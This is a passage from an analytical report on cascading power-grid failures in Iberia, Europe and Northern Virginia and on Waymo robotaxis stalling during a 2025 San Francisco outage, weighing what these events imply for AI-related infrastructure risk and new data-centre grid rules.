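The Iberian blackout of 2025 provides better evidence on this point. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a detailed summary of the official report, states that voice communications failed at local distribution companies and power stations during the restoration, though the national grid operators' own systems kept working. The investigators listed this among the problems that slowed recovery, so the grid's dependence on communications did matter, but after the collapse. They recommended that grid operators and important power stations have at least 24 hours of telephone and data links that do not depend on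 public networks.

### Rising voltage in Spain and Portugal

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost power. Digital Substation, an engineering publication, reports that both countries lost all their demand, 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal. ENTSO-E, UCTE's successor, convened a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators, whose leaders came from two unaffected countries.

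The cause was high voltage. Operators control voltage largely through reactive power, which is energy that moves back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Equipment raises the voltage nearby when it supplies reactive power and lowers it when it absorbs reactive power. Long high-voltage lines supply reactive power when they are lightly loaded.

In the half-hour before the blackout, power flows on the European grid oscillated twice. Spanish and French operators damped the oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but this left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. Earlier, when the oscillations pulled voltage down, operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power.

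The main events happened within a minute and a half. The table draws on ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing on the panel's findings, and on Power Magazine's account.

| Time | What happened | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants reduced output; smaller ones reduced output or disconnected | About 700 MW |
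| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnected several plants | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnected | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnected | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | – |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnected; the link to Morocco had already gone | – |
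| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnected | – |

Most of Spain's renewable plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output. When a plant halved its output, it also halved its absorption, even if the voltage was already too high. A plant that disconnected to protect itself from high voltage stopped absorbing. This raised the voltage for the plants still connected, and more of them disconnected.

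In terms of the small-gain theorem, this loop added to the original disturbance and evidently magnified it on each pass that afternoon. The Virginia data centres also raised the voltage when they disconnected, though they did so by removing demand.

Rooftop solar panels formed a second feedback loop. Data from two manufacturers showed that small systems disconnected as the main grid's voltage rose. Their owners then drew more power from the grid. This changed the power flows and left some lines more lightly loaded, so those lines supplied even more reactive power. Neither national nor local operators could monitor or control most of these systems.

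The first large loss in the Spanish blackout was only 355 MW, about 1 per cent of the demand that eventually lost power. A grid that meets the N-1 rule should survive that easily. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, argued that the cumulative circumstances went far beyond the N-1 rule. This is fair as a count of the failures, but it doesn't explain why they happened together. The rule treats the first loss as a single event, while in Spain each loss made the next more likely.

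### Settings that left no room

Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to run at up to 435 kilovolts for short periods, while Portugal's limit was 420. Spanish generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on when they had entered service. Each set of rules was perhaps reasonable for the equipment it covered, but together they left at most 5 kilovolts between the highest voltage permitted on the grid and the voltage at which a plant was allowed to disconnect, and for some plants they left no margin.

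The panel found that many plants had overvoltage settings below the required thresholds, and that some settings acted instantly, without waiting for a brief spike to pass. In a report on the panel's earlier findings, Modern Power Systems notes that the main grid was at 417.9 kilovolts when the Granada transformer tripped, which was within even the Portuguese limit. EPRI, an American research institute for the electricity industry, explains that fast changes on the 400-kilovolt side produced excessive voltage on the 220-kilovolt side, where protective devices then operated. The danger on the owner's side of the transformer was therefore real, though an operator watching the main grid would have had little reason to expect a trip.

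Other defences were not ready. At 12:32, about 58 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in use. Operators had to switch the rest by hand and did not have time. Some conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than they should have, and Spanish rules imposed no financial penalty for this. EPRI adds that fewer voltage-controlling units were scheduled that day than on any other day recorded in 2025. One generator had become unavailable the night before, and nobody had replaced it.

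Automatic defence plans worked as designed in both countries but failed to prevent the blackout. They cut off customers when frequency falls, which helps when a grid has too little generation. They could not lower the voltage, and the customers they cut off stopped absorbing any reactive power they had been taking from the grid. According to the panel's simulations, a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but more heavy rotating machinery would not have kept Spain synchronised with the European grid.

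The panel's summary in ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes this as the first blackout in continental Europe to involve a cascade of rising voltage and disconnecting generators. A worst-case estimate based on earlier European blackouts would have missed it. The official scale for classifying incidents also fitted it badly, because it counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds. *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), a blog post that reproduces part of the panel's report, reports that Spanish voltage was above 1.1 per unit, or 440 kilovolts, for 16 seconds, so the high voltage that brought down two national grids did not count as a violation.

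The failure stopped at the French border, where the lines disconnected when the two sides fell out of step. Only a small part of southwestern France had a brief disturbance. Losing those lines is not enough to black out Iberia. *Final report on the power system separation of Iberia from Continental Europe*, by ACER, the EU's agency for energy regulators, describes an earlier separation on 24 July 2021 that lasted about an hour. Some customers lost power, but the grid suffered no major damage. Even then, ACER warned that small generators connected to local networks must not disconnect in a disturbance.

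### A split that Europe contained

On 8 January 2021, the European grid split in two, but almost nobody lost power. ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Synchronous Area Separation on 08 January 2021* (2021) locates the first fault in a substation at Ernestinovo in Croatia. Lines in a substation meet at metal conductors called busbars, and a switch called a busbar coupler connects one busbar to another. The coupler at Ernestinovo was carrying a lot of power from the Balkans, where the weather was warm and demand was low after the Orthodox Christmas holiday, to colder countries in the north-west.

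The coupler had a protective device that would open it if the current rose too high. But the model that the Croatian operator supplied for Europe's shared security calculations represented the two busbars as a single point, which left out the coupler. The automatic N-1 calculation therefore could not test what would happen if the coupler opened. The local bound was a maximum over a list of failures that did not include this one.

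The dispatchers received several high-current alarms between 12:00 and 14:00, but forecasts predicted no further overload, and they judged the situation stable. After 14:00 the current rose above the forecast. The dispatchers were still discussing what to do when the coupler opened at 14:04:25.

The power moved to transformers in the same substation, which overloaded and disconnected, and then to neighbouring lines. A line in Serbia tripped next. By then the power stations on either side had drifted so far out of step that the remaining lines could not keep them synchronised. Within 20 seconds, relays had opened every line from the Romania-Ukraine border to the Adriatic coast.

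Up to this point, the failures had spread as fast as those in Spain. They left the north-western part of the grid 5,800 MW short and the south-eastern part with a surplus of the same size. Frequency fell to 49.74 Hz in the north-west and rose to 50.6 Hz in the south-east, where it changed five times as fast. Since the imbalance was the same size in both parts, the south-east probably had about a fifth as much rotating machinery to resist the change.

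Several automatic measures then acted in the north-west:

- France disconnected about 1,300 MW of industrial customers, and Italy about 400 MW, under contracts that allow it.
- Direct-current links brought in up to 535 MW from the Nordic grid and 60 MW from Great Britain.
- Power stations raised their output as the frequency fell, and some activated additional reserves.

The first four figures total about 2,300 MW, or 40 per cent of the shortfall, so much of the rest had to come from power stations. In the south-east, power stations reduced their output, and a protection scheme in Turkey disconnected 975 MW of generation, which prevented a local blackout. Operators reconnected the two halves about an hour after the split.

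These measures all moved the frequency back towards normal, which made further disconnections less likely. In Spain, the generators' protective disconnections pushed the voltage further from normal. Both grids' automatic defences worked as designed, but they were built for the kind of disturbance that the European split produced.

The safety margin was also smaller than the outcome suggests. About 5,200 MW of generation disconnected during the event, even though frequency never left the range of 49 to 51 Hz in which newer plants must stay connected. Older national rules permitted some of these disconnections, but others broke the rules. The disconnections would have helped reduce the surplus in the south-east but deepened the shortage in the north-west. ENTSO-E expected a larger frequency deviation to disconnect a much higher share of generation.

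### What the four events have in common

The time available to respond varied far more than the nature of the first fault.

| Event | First fault | Time until the grid split | Demand cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America, August 2003 | A line touched a tree | 65 minutes | 61,800 MW |
| Italy, September 2003 | A tree fell on a line | A little over 20 minutes | The whole country |
| Europe, January 2021 | A coupler disconnected on overload | About a minute | About 2,000 MW, mostly under contract |
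| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | A transformer disconnected on overvoltage | 24 seconds | About 31,500 MW |

In the two events of 2003, people had time to act but lacked information or agreement. In the two later ones, nobody could have intervened once the first component tripped, and the outcome depended on settings engineers had chosen long before and on how much margin operators had left that day. Anyone who claims that human supervisors will contain an AI failure should therefore state how quickly the failure could spread, since supervision that would have been adequate in Ohio would have been too slow to help in Spain.

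Protective devices spread the failure in all four events, mostly by working as their owners had set them. The Sammis-Star relay and the coupler's overload protection each disconnected equipment that was carrying too much current. Correcting the wrong settings in Spain would have helped, but a plant with correct settings could still have disconnected at 440 kilovolts and stopped absorbing reactive power.

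Operators lacked information for a different reason in each case. FirstEnergy's computers held the correct readings but raised no alarm. Croatia's model left out the component that failed. In Spain, nobody was collecting data on most rooftop panels. Better alarms would have helped only at FirstEnergy, and an AI adviser trained on the Croatian model would have missed the same component that the engineers using it did.

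Spare margin also protected only against specific kinds of failure. Iberia ran short of reactive power, while the European grid in 2021 lacked capacity on one switch and stability across a long corridor. Extra rotating machinery would not have prevented the blackout in Spain. An operator who reports a healthy reserve therefore needs to say which kind of failure it covers.

JRC, the European Commission's research centre, found a similar pattern in several 2003 blackouts: a trivial first event, such as contact with a tree, combined with other problems, such as equipment already out of service. But investigators look hardest at failures that grew. ENTSO-E's expert panels are mandated to investigate only incidents in the top two classes of its scale, so even the 2021 split, which was contained, was a major incident. Most line outages in the Bonneville log did not spread, and nobody wrote detailed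 reports on the state of the grid on those days.

This selection makes common weaknesses look more dangerous than they are. If operators had a serious gap in their information on half of all ordinary days, investigators would find such a gap before all four events one time in 16, even if the gaps had played no part in them. FirstEnergy's alarms had failed before 2003 without causing a blackout, and one employee told investigators that this was not unusual. The official findings are more convincing because they often rest on simulations of what would have happened otherwise, for example with the 1,500 MW of load shedding in Ohio or the larger reactive reserve in Spain.

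No AI system was at fault in any of these events. They are evidence of what can happen after a small fault from any source, but not of how often an AI would cause one. An AI failure may also be harder to stop than these events suggest, because a faulty controller that remains connected can keep issuing commands while operators try to recover, whereas a tree that has touched a line does nothing more once the line is dead.

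## Data centres that leave the grid together

Data centres in Northern Virginia have repeatedly left the grid together after a single transmission line failed. Each time, the utility's equipment correctly disconnected the faulty line, and the data centres' own equipment then disconnected the data centres. PJM counts three large events, on 10 July 2024, 17 February 2025 and 22 July 2026. The most recent was about two and a half times as large as either of the others.

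In each of these incidents, sensors, timers and counters with fixed settings moved the data centres to backup power, and no AI made a wrong decision. Neither PJM nor Dominion has reported how much of the lost demand came from AI workloads.

### How a site moves to backup power

Servers need the same power whatever happens to the grid's voltage. Power is voltage multiplied by current, so if the voltage falls by half, the equipment that feeds the servers has to draw twice the current. It soon reaches its current limit, and an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) then switches the servers to battery power.

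Schneider Electric, which makes these systems, described its older models at NERC's *Emerging Large Loads Technical Conference* (2026). When a voltage dip pushes one of these units to its current limit, the unit moves the whole load to its battery. It then waits for one second of stable voltage and, by default, takes ten seconds to return the load to the grid. A dip that lasts a twentieth of a second can therefore reduce a site's demand for more than ten seconds.

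The batteries last only long enough to cover a short disturbance or the time a generator takes to start. Some sites instead use a rotary system, in which a spinning flywheel supplies power while a diesel engine starts. According to NERC's review of the 2024 event, a battery system usually returns to the grid by itself, but somebody typically has to switch a rotary system back by hand.

Some owners also use a counting rule. After a certain number of voltage dips in a given period, typically three within a minute, the site switches to backup power and stays there until somebody reconnects it. Owners presumably use the rule because a grid with three dips in a minute may be about to fail, and because repeated transfers wear out batteries. But it means the grid can lose the site's demand for hours after a few very short dips.

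### Six dips in 82 seconds

Many short circuits on power lines, such as those from lightning, disappear once the current stops. Utilities therefore program their breakers to reconnect a line automatically after a fault. If the short circuit is still there, the breakers open again within a few hundredths of a second, but the attempt causes another voltage dip across the area.

On 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed and left a permanent short circuit on a 230-kilovolt line. The breakers at the two ends each tried three times to reconnect the line, first simultaneously and then alternately, so the area had six voltage dips in 82 seconds. On 22 July 2026, the breakers on another line repeated this sequence with almost identical timing.

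| Cause of the dip | Time after the fault, 2024 | Duration, 2024 | Time after the fault, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original fault | 0 s | 42 ms | 0 s |
| Both ends reconnect | 0.5 s | 66 ms | Within about 1 s |
| One end reconnects | 15.9 s | 58 ms | 16 s |
| The other end reconnects | 21.3 s | 50 ms | 21 s |
| One end reconnects | 76.2 s | 66 ms | 76 s |
| The other end reconnects | 81.7 s | 59 ms | 81 s |

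In 2024, the voltage was low for only about a third of a second in total, but the third dip came less than 16 seconds after the first, soon enough to trigger the counting rule. About 1,260 MW of demand, 84 per cent of the total loss of about 1,500 MW, left the grid at that moment and did not return for hours.

A small change to either the sites' settings or the breakers' might have prevented most of the disconnections. At most four dips fell within any one minute, so a site set to disconnect after five would have stayed connected. Sites would also have stayed connected if the breakers had waited a little over a minute before their second round of attempts, although this would have delayed the line's return after a temporary fault. Each setting was reasonable by itself, but nobody had checked them against each other.

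Grid engineers did not know about the counting rule beforehand. *Data Center Event* (Bauer, 2025) reports that NERC found the demand had not come back and learned from the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, that some sites lock themselves out after repeated dips. The utility could not have predicted the loss from its own records, because the relevant settings belonged to its customers.

Bauer counts about 60 separate data-centre connections at 25 to 30 substations, with losses of 2 to 85 MW each, so the largest loss was less than 6 per cent of the total.

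Less information is available about the event of 17 February 2025. PJM Inside Lines puts the loss at about 1,500 MW, while *Practical Guidance and Considerations for Large Load Interconnections* (Thomas, Quint and Baker, 2025) gives 1,800 MW. *A New Threat to Power Grids* (Blunt and Hiller, 2026) reports that roughly 40 data centres switched to backup power after a high-voltage line malfunctioned.

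Katelynn Vance, a planning manager at Dominion, told NERC's conference in February 2026 that the utility had seen several smaller losses of demand since July 2024, ranging from 500 to 1,700 MW. Each affected 18 to 40 substations. In the first two events, the demand took more than three hours to return, but in the others most of it was back within about 15 minutes.

Vance also reported that some data centres stayed connected throughout, regardless of their distance from the fault. Some companies' sites responded differently from one another even when they received similar dips. This is good evidence that the equipment and its settings mattered more than the severity of the disturbance, and that the losses were avoidable.

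### The morning of 22 July 2026

Dominion's preliminary findings, published with Wharton's slides, trace the 2026 fault to badly tightened bolts. A connection apparently overheated until a conductor pulled free. Dominion recorded a loss of 2,970 MW at 07:56:33 and another of 1,099 MW at 07:57:40. Demand in its area fell 22 per cent between consecutive one-minute readings, from 17,448 MW to 13,579 MW.

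Much of the surplus power flowed to neighbouring grids, and PJM's exports rose from 2,119 MW to 5,304 MW in half a minute. Because the surplus spread over the whole Eastern Interconnection, the frequency rose only to 60.092 Hz, compared with 60.047 Hz in 2024.

Grid operators track the imbalance in their own area using the area control error. PJM's reached 3,928 MW. NERC's standard allows 30 minutes to bring the error back within limits, and PJM did so within nine minutes.

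The voltage also came down quickly. Protective devices disconnected capacitor banks, operators switched in reactors, and nearby power stations absorbed reactive power. In the Iberian blackout of 2025, by contrast, generators disconnected as the voltage rose. The data centres returned to the grid within 30 minutes.

In August, PJM Inside Lines wrote that the grid "did not experience significant reliability impacts". In November, when PJM asked for new rules, PJM Inside Lines described such events as serious threats to reliability. PJM had more reason to stress the danger by then, but both descriptions can be true. The grid coped with this loss even though nobody had designed it for losses of this kind.

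The two waves add up to 4,069 MW, but PJM's total demand fell by only 3,779 MW and demand in Dominion's area by 3,869 MW, which leaves a gap of 200 to 290 MW. Neither company's slides explain the gap. The most likely reason is that some battery systems from the first wave had returned to the grid before the second wave left. By Dominion's timeline they had 67 seconds to return, and a typical battery system needs only about 11. A return of 7 to 10 per cent of the first wave would account for the whole gap. Differences between the two companies' meters could also account for some of it.

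### Whether the second wave was a cascade

According to Wharton, the event was a cascade in which the first wave of disconnections raised the voltage, and the high voltage caused the second wave. The two waves may instead have had a common cause, if the sites in the second wave were responding to the breakers' last two attempts to reconnect the line, at 07:57:25 and 07:57:30.

Dominion's preliminary conclusions give some support to a common cause, since they describe the data centres as leaving the grid "during the reclosing events". Some sites may have been set to tolerate more dips than others.

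The available voltage readings also slightly favour a common cause. PJM's charts show voltages below 244 kilovolts, or 1.06 per unit, at six 230-kilovolt stations, and the older Schneider units tolerate at least 1.15 per unit. However, the voltage was probably higher close to the data centres, and other manufacturers' equipment may be more sensitive.

The demand readings suggest otherwise. PJM's total demand reached its lowest point at 07:56:45, almost a minute before the second wave in Dominion's timeline, and Dominion's own reading for 07:57 already shows the full loss. If those times are right, nearly all the data centres had left before the last two attempts to reconnect the line, so those attempts can't have caused the second wave, though the dips at 07:56:25 and 07:56:30 could have. But the times may not be comparable, since one system may record an average over a minute or report a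 change several seconds late.

The cause therefore remains uncertain, though better records could settle it. Each site's UPS log should show whether the site left the grid because of low voltage, high voltage or the number of voltage dips. Dominion had installed detailed meters at 51 data centres by February 2026. Investigators could use them to match the voltage at each site to the moment it disconnected.

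### What a ratio of 0.37 would mean

If the first wave did cause the second, each megawatt in the first led to 1,099/2,970, or 0.37, megawatts in the second. This propagation ratio, measured in megawatts, is below 1, so the cascade would die out if the ratio stayed constant. A third wave of about 410 MW would have followed, then one of 150 MW, and the total would have approached 4,700 MW.

Neither company reported a third wave. By then, automatic equipment and operators were lowering the voltage, and the most sensitive sites had already disconnected. The two main data-centre clusters, in Loudoun and Prince William counties, have a combined maximum demand of about 6,400 MW, so a large share of their load was off the grid after two waves. A low ratio late in a cascade can mean that most vulnerable sites have already disconnected.

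One event also gives very little information about the next, because the ratio of 0.37 is not a fixed property of the grid. As in the earlier voltage loop example, adding data centres with the same settings raises the ratio. If developers tripled the load in the same area and the grid stayed as it was, the ratio would roughly triple to 1.1. PJM Inside Lines reports that PJM serves about 10,000 MW of large computational load and expects up to 30,000 MW more by 2030. The 1.1 figure is not a forecast, though, because those sites will be spread over a much larger region and utilities will build new lines to serve them.

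The ratio may also rise with the size of the initial loss, because protective equipment ignores a small rise in voltage and reacts to a larger one. In 2024, the voltage reached 1.07 per unit after a loss of about 1,500 MW, and NERC described no second wave caused by high voltage. In the larger event, the first wave of 2,970 MW may have been enough to start one. Two events can't establish a trend, but an operator who extrapolated from the smaller event would not have expected a second wave.

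If both waves had a common cause, the figure of 0.37 would only compare how many megawatts left early with how many left late, and could not be read as a propagation ratio.

### The case for sensitive settings

Data-centre owners had good reasons for their settings. Savalia, the data-centre engineer, argues in Power Magazine that switching to a battery does an owner no harm, while dropping a rack of servers "costs everything". The industry also chose its approach when it was too small to affect the grid noticeably. Most designs follow a voltage curve from the Information Technology Industry Council. ESIG, an energy research group, notes that the curve is meant to protect sensitive equipment inside a facility.

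Staying connected can also put equipment at risk, because voltage and frequency disturbances can damage the controls of mechanical and electrical equipment, according to *Near miss highlights need for new grid codes* (Smolaks, 2026), an analysis for the Uptime Institute, a data-centre advisory firm. Many sites protect their servers with a UPS but leave cooling equipment exposed. Owners could install larger systems that protect everything, at extra cost.

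Savalia concedes that some existing sites can't ride through these disturbances, and that some would need design changes that take years. He also asks utilities to publish their reconnection sequences, which is fair because an owner can't choose a sensible counting rule without knowing how many dips the local breakers will produce.

The objections are weaker where a software change would be enough. Schneider's updated software lets some existing units draw on the grid and the battery together when voltage is between 0.5 and 0.85 per unit. During a deeper dip, the unit relies on its battery, but if voltage recovers within 1.5 seconds, it restores 90 per cent of its demand within 0.3 seconds of the recovery. The servers stay protected, and the grid loses the load for a much shorter time.

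Owners who keep the old settings save money and trouble, while grid operators and other customers bear most of the added risk. This is the usual argument for regulation, and it applies even if no one was careless. Savalia himself says that no individual setting was wrong.

### Power swings from AI training

AI training can disturb the grid even when no line has failed and no site has switched to backup power. Thousands of chips work on the same calculation, pause to exchange results and then resume, so their power demand can rise and fall together. In an ordinary data centre, the fluctuations from thousands of unrelated jobs tend to average out.

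*Best Practices for Large Load Interconnections* (Zahedi, Zamani and Anilkumar, 2025) compares the rules of seven North American utilities and grid operators. Only Southern Company set a numerical limit, 20 MW a minute, on how fast demand may change in normal operation. A 200 MW training job that pauses for a second would break that limit by a wide margin, since its demand would have to take at least ten minutes to fall to zero. To comply, the owner would need batteries or some other way to smooth the demand.

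The timing of swings in demand matters as well as their size. Generators and long transmission corridors have natural frequencies at which they oscillate, and a moderate change in demand that repeats at one of these frequencies can build up a large oscillation. Reactive Technologies, a grid-monitoring company, told NERC's conference that computing loads might set off twisting vibrations in generator shafts, and that demand could change faster than power stations respond.

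The mechanism behind these oscillations is known and worth measuring, but so far there is little public evidence of harm, much less than for the mass disconnections. The CIGRE US National Committee (2025), an engineering association, lists one oscillation caused by computing load in Texas and another in Dominion's area, but doesn't attribute either to AI training. NERC's working group considers the lack of limits on such oscillations a gap in existing rules.

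A swing in power demand from AI training could also start a larger event. During normal operation, one owner's data centre could pull the local voltage low enough to make another owner's site switch to its battery as a fail-safe. No such sequence appears in the Virginia investigations or the Texas list.

### How much demand Texas could lose

The Texas grid has only limited links to the rest of the continent, so it is less able to send surplus power to neighbouring grids, and the same sudden loss of demand raises its frequency further. If the frequency rises too far, power stations disconnect to avoid damage, and the grid can go from too much generation to too little.

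ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, has estimated that losing more than about 2,600 MW of demand at once would put the system at risk of failure, as Blunt and Hiller report. The loss in Virginia in July 2026 was almost one and a half times that. The limit presumably varies with the time of day, since the grid's frequency changes faster when fewer heavy generators are running.

Thirty-five sites of 75 MW each disconnecting together would exceed the limit. According to ERCOT's presentation to NERC's conference, about 5,700 MW of large loads that had gone through its connection process were operating by February 2026. Most of the recorded losses in Texas have involved cryptocurrency mines. One loss reduced demand by about 1,500 MW, more than half the limit, with no known contribution from AI.

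New ride-through rules took effect in Texas in August 2026. According to Egan and Choi (2026), in *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements*, the rules exempt any site that was operating or had approval to connect by 14 November 2025, along with some sites that had signed agreements. The rules can therefore slow the growth of the problem, but much of the load that created it may keep its old settings. Smolaks reports that some data-centre operators opposed even these rules, arguing that ERCOT was moving too fast and lacked the authority.

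### Rules for computational loads

American regulators began with the companies that run the grid. On 4 May 2026, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), with seven actions for grid owners, planners and operators. These include collecting data centres' protective settings, installing fault recorders and setting up direct communication with the sites. Planners should also look for single faults that could cause many sites to disconnect at once, and add them to the list of events the grid must survive. This would fill the gap in the N-1 rule that the 2024 event exposed.

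Companies had to respond to the alert by 3 August, but NERC can't penalise them for failing to carry out the actions in it. The alert also doesn't apply directly to data centres. One action is meant to prevent customers from losing supply after a properly cleared fault, but it excludes customers who disconnect themselves, as happened in Virginia. It does encourage grid owners to work with those customers on better settings.

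The alert also asks planners to find out what each site does, such as training AI models, answering AI users' requests or mining cryptocurrency. If they collect this information and publish the totals, investigators will be able to estimate the AI share of a lost load.

On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to submit its first enforceable standards for computational loads by the end of the year. Members approved them in a final ballot in October (Patel, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*, 2026). NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026).

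NERC planned its first phase around connection requirements and the data needed to model each site, and left minimum ride-through requirements until 2027. The draft rules that Wharton describes would require sites of 50 MW or more to register. In 2024, the average loss at each connection was only about 25 MW. Some sites have several connections and would reach the threshold, but a group of smaller sites could cause a large loss without any of them having to register.

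PJM's proposal goes further. Its filing of 16 November would set ride-through requirements for sites of 50 MW or more from 16 January 2027, and existing sites would have at least a year to comply. In September, PJM called the pattern of disconnections "unsustainable", according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes Reliability Standards to Manage Large Load Disconnection Events* (2026). PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026), from the same month, gives the following limits, which PJM could still change before filing.

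| Voltage, per unit | Minimum time a site must stay connected |
|---|---|
| Above 1.20 | None |
| Above 1.10, up to 1.20 | 1 second |
| 0.90 to 1.10 | No time limit |
| 0.80 to just under 0.90 | 2 seconds |
| 0.50 to just under 0.80 | 0.5 seconds |
| Below 0.50 | 0.25 seconds |

A site may reduce its demand during a dip below 0.90 per unit, but it must restore at least 90 per cent within two seconds of the voltage returning to normal. The dips in 2024 were between 0.25 and 0.40 per unit and lasted at most 66 milliseconds, so a site that met these limits would have ridden through each of them.

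The draft also bans counting rules, except where equipment can't work without one. In that case, the site must tolerate at least six dips in 90 seconds. That would cover the sequences of 2024 and 2026 but not a seventh dip, which a fault on a second line could easily cause. Dominion already requires new large customers to ride through six dips. AEP, another utility in PJM's region, requires only two, so a site that just met AEP's rule could disconnect partway through a sequence like Dominion's.

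The draft offers less protection against a cascade of rising voltage. A site must stay connected indefinitely at up to 1.10 per unit, which would have covered the 2024 peak of 1.07. Above 1.10, it may disconnect after one second. If a large first loss of load pushed the voltage to 1.12 and operators needed a minute to bring it down, every site in the area could disconnect without breaking the rule. PJM would have to prevent this by limiting the first loss or ensuring that the grid can automatically lower its voltage within that second.

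Rules for returning to the grid are less developed. Smolaks points out that sites recharge their batteries when they reconnect, so their demand can be higher than before they left. PJM plans to develop limits in early 2027 on how fast large computational loads may change their demand. Until then, operators depend largely on local agreements and on the data centres not all reconnecting at once.

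## Robotaxis, cloud services and trading programs in operation

Data centres in Virginia disturbed the grid by disconnecting from it, but in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, a grid failure disrupted a fleet of driverless taxis. A substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, Fortune reported, and many traffic lights went dark. Some of the cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, stopped at the dark intersections and waited for a person to tell them they could go.

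### A help desk for several hundred cars

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's blog post about the outage, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, they passed more than 7,000 dark signals on 20 December. But a car sometimes sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to cross, then waits for the answer. Waymo introduced this check out of caution in its early days. During the outage, many cars sent requests at about the same time, the workers fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

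A help desk that can answer 100 requests an hour can keep up with 80. At 300 an hour, its backlog grows by 200 every hour, so a car that sends a request at the end of the first hour waits two hours behind 200 others. If requests then drop back to 80 an hour, the desk can reduce the backlog by only 20 an hour and needs ten hours to clear it. If the company instead suspends its service and no new requests arrive, the desk still needs two hours.

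A backlog can also create more work. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noticed in images of the outage that some robotaxis were blocking others. Suppose the blocked cars also send requests, and each request leads to 0.2 more on average. The 300 requests an hour become 300/(1 − 0.2), or 375, and the backlog grows by 275 an hour. On an ordinary day this number is probably close to zero instead of 0.2, because workers answer a car's request before it has blocked anyone. It rises as cars wait longer, so extra help is most useful in the first few minutes.

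Waymo may not simply have had too few people. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. If each of the 7,000 crossings had taken a minute of a worker's time, the total would have been about 117 hours, which 70 people could finish in an hour and 40 minutes. Only some of the crossings needed a person, and the crossings were spread over a longer period. This check is rough, because the remote workers also serve other cities and Waymo may have had fewer of them in December. But it suggests that the requests bunched together, took much longer than a minute each, or were slow to reach a free worker.

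Smith speculates in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone would. Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell (2025) report in *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* that a Waymo spokesperson gave another reason, that the outage had affected local connectivity and so delayed the confirmations. Outsiders can't easily check either explanation. US Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their remote staff step in, and all seven refused to say (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, *Remote Back Seat Operators*).

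### What the city's records add

The fullest accounts are two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. One is by Waymo (2026). The other, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), is also on behalf of the city's police, fire and emergency departments. The table combines the two accounts.

| Time | Event |
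|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Waymo detects the first dark signals |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power; city dispatchers start calling its emergency hotline |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above normal |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, and a disabled Waymo car stops it on the way |
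| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives more reports of trouble than at any other time that day |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which the car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96 per cent of these ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo cautions that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. In its summary of a later city hearing, SFCTA, the county transportation authority, gave the figure as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it counts stops, an average of about two per car. According to the same summary, people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times.

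In January, a Waymo representative told the commission that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The fire department's records list three instances, including one that delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and another that stopped a unit on its way to a working fire. A stopped car also held up a public transit vehicle for 41 minutes.

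The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The true number was probably higher, because city staff had little time to write reports. SFMTA concedes that it is hard to separate the effects of the stranded cars from those of the outage, which would have disrupted traffic anyway. Delays to particular vehicles are therefore better evidence than the totals, because dispatch records tie each delay to a particular car.

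Waymo's hotline also became overloaded. City dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The power failure had already made the dispatchers busier, with emergency calls to the city about 40 per cent above average, and waiting for Waymo took up more of their time.

The power failure was a common cause that led many cars to request help at once. The backlog of requests then started a short cascade, because it left cars stopped in the road, where they delayed emergency vehicles. The driving software contributed by requesting help when it was uncertain, as its engineers intended. Neither filing attributes the stoppages to a car misreading a signal.

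### Whether Waymo should have stopped sooner

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving car safety, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. He thought Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the cars began having problems.

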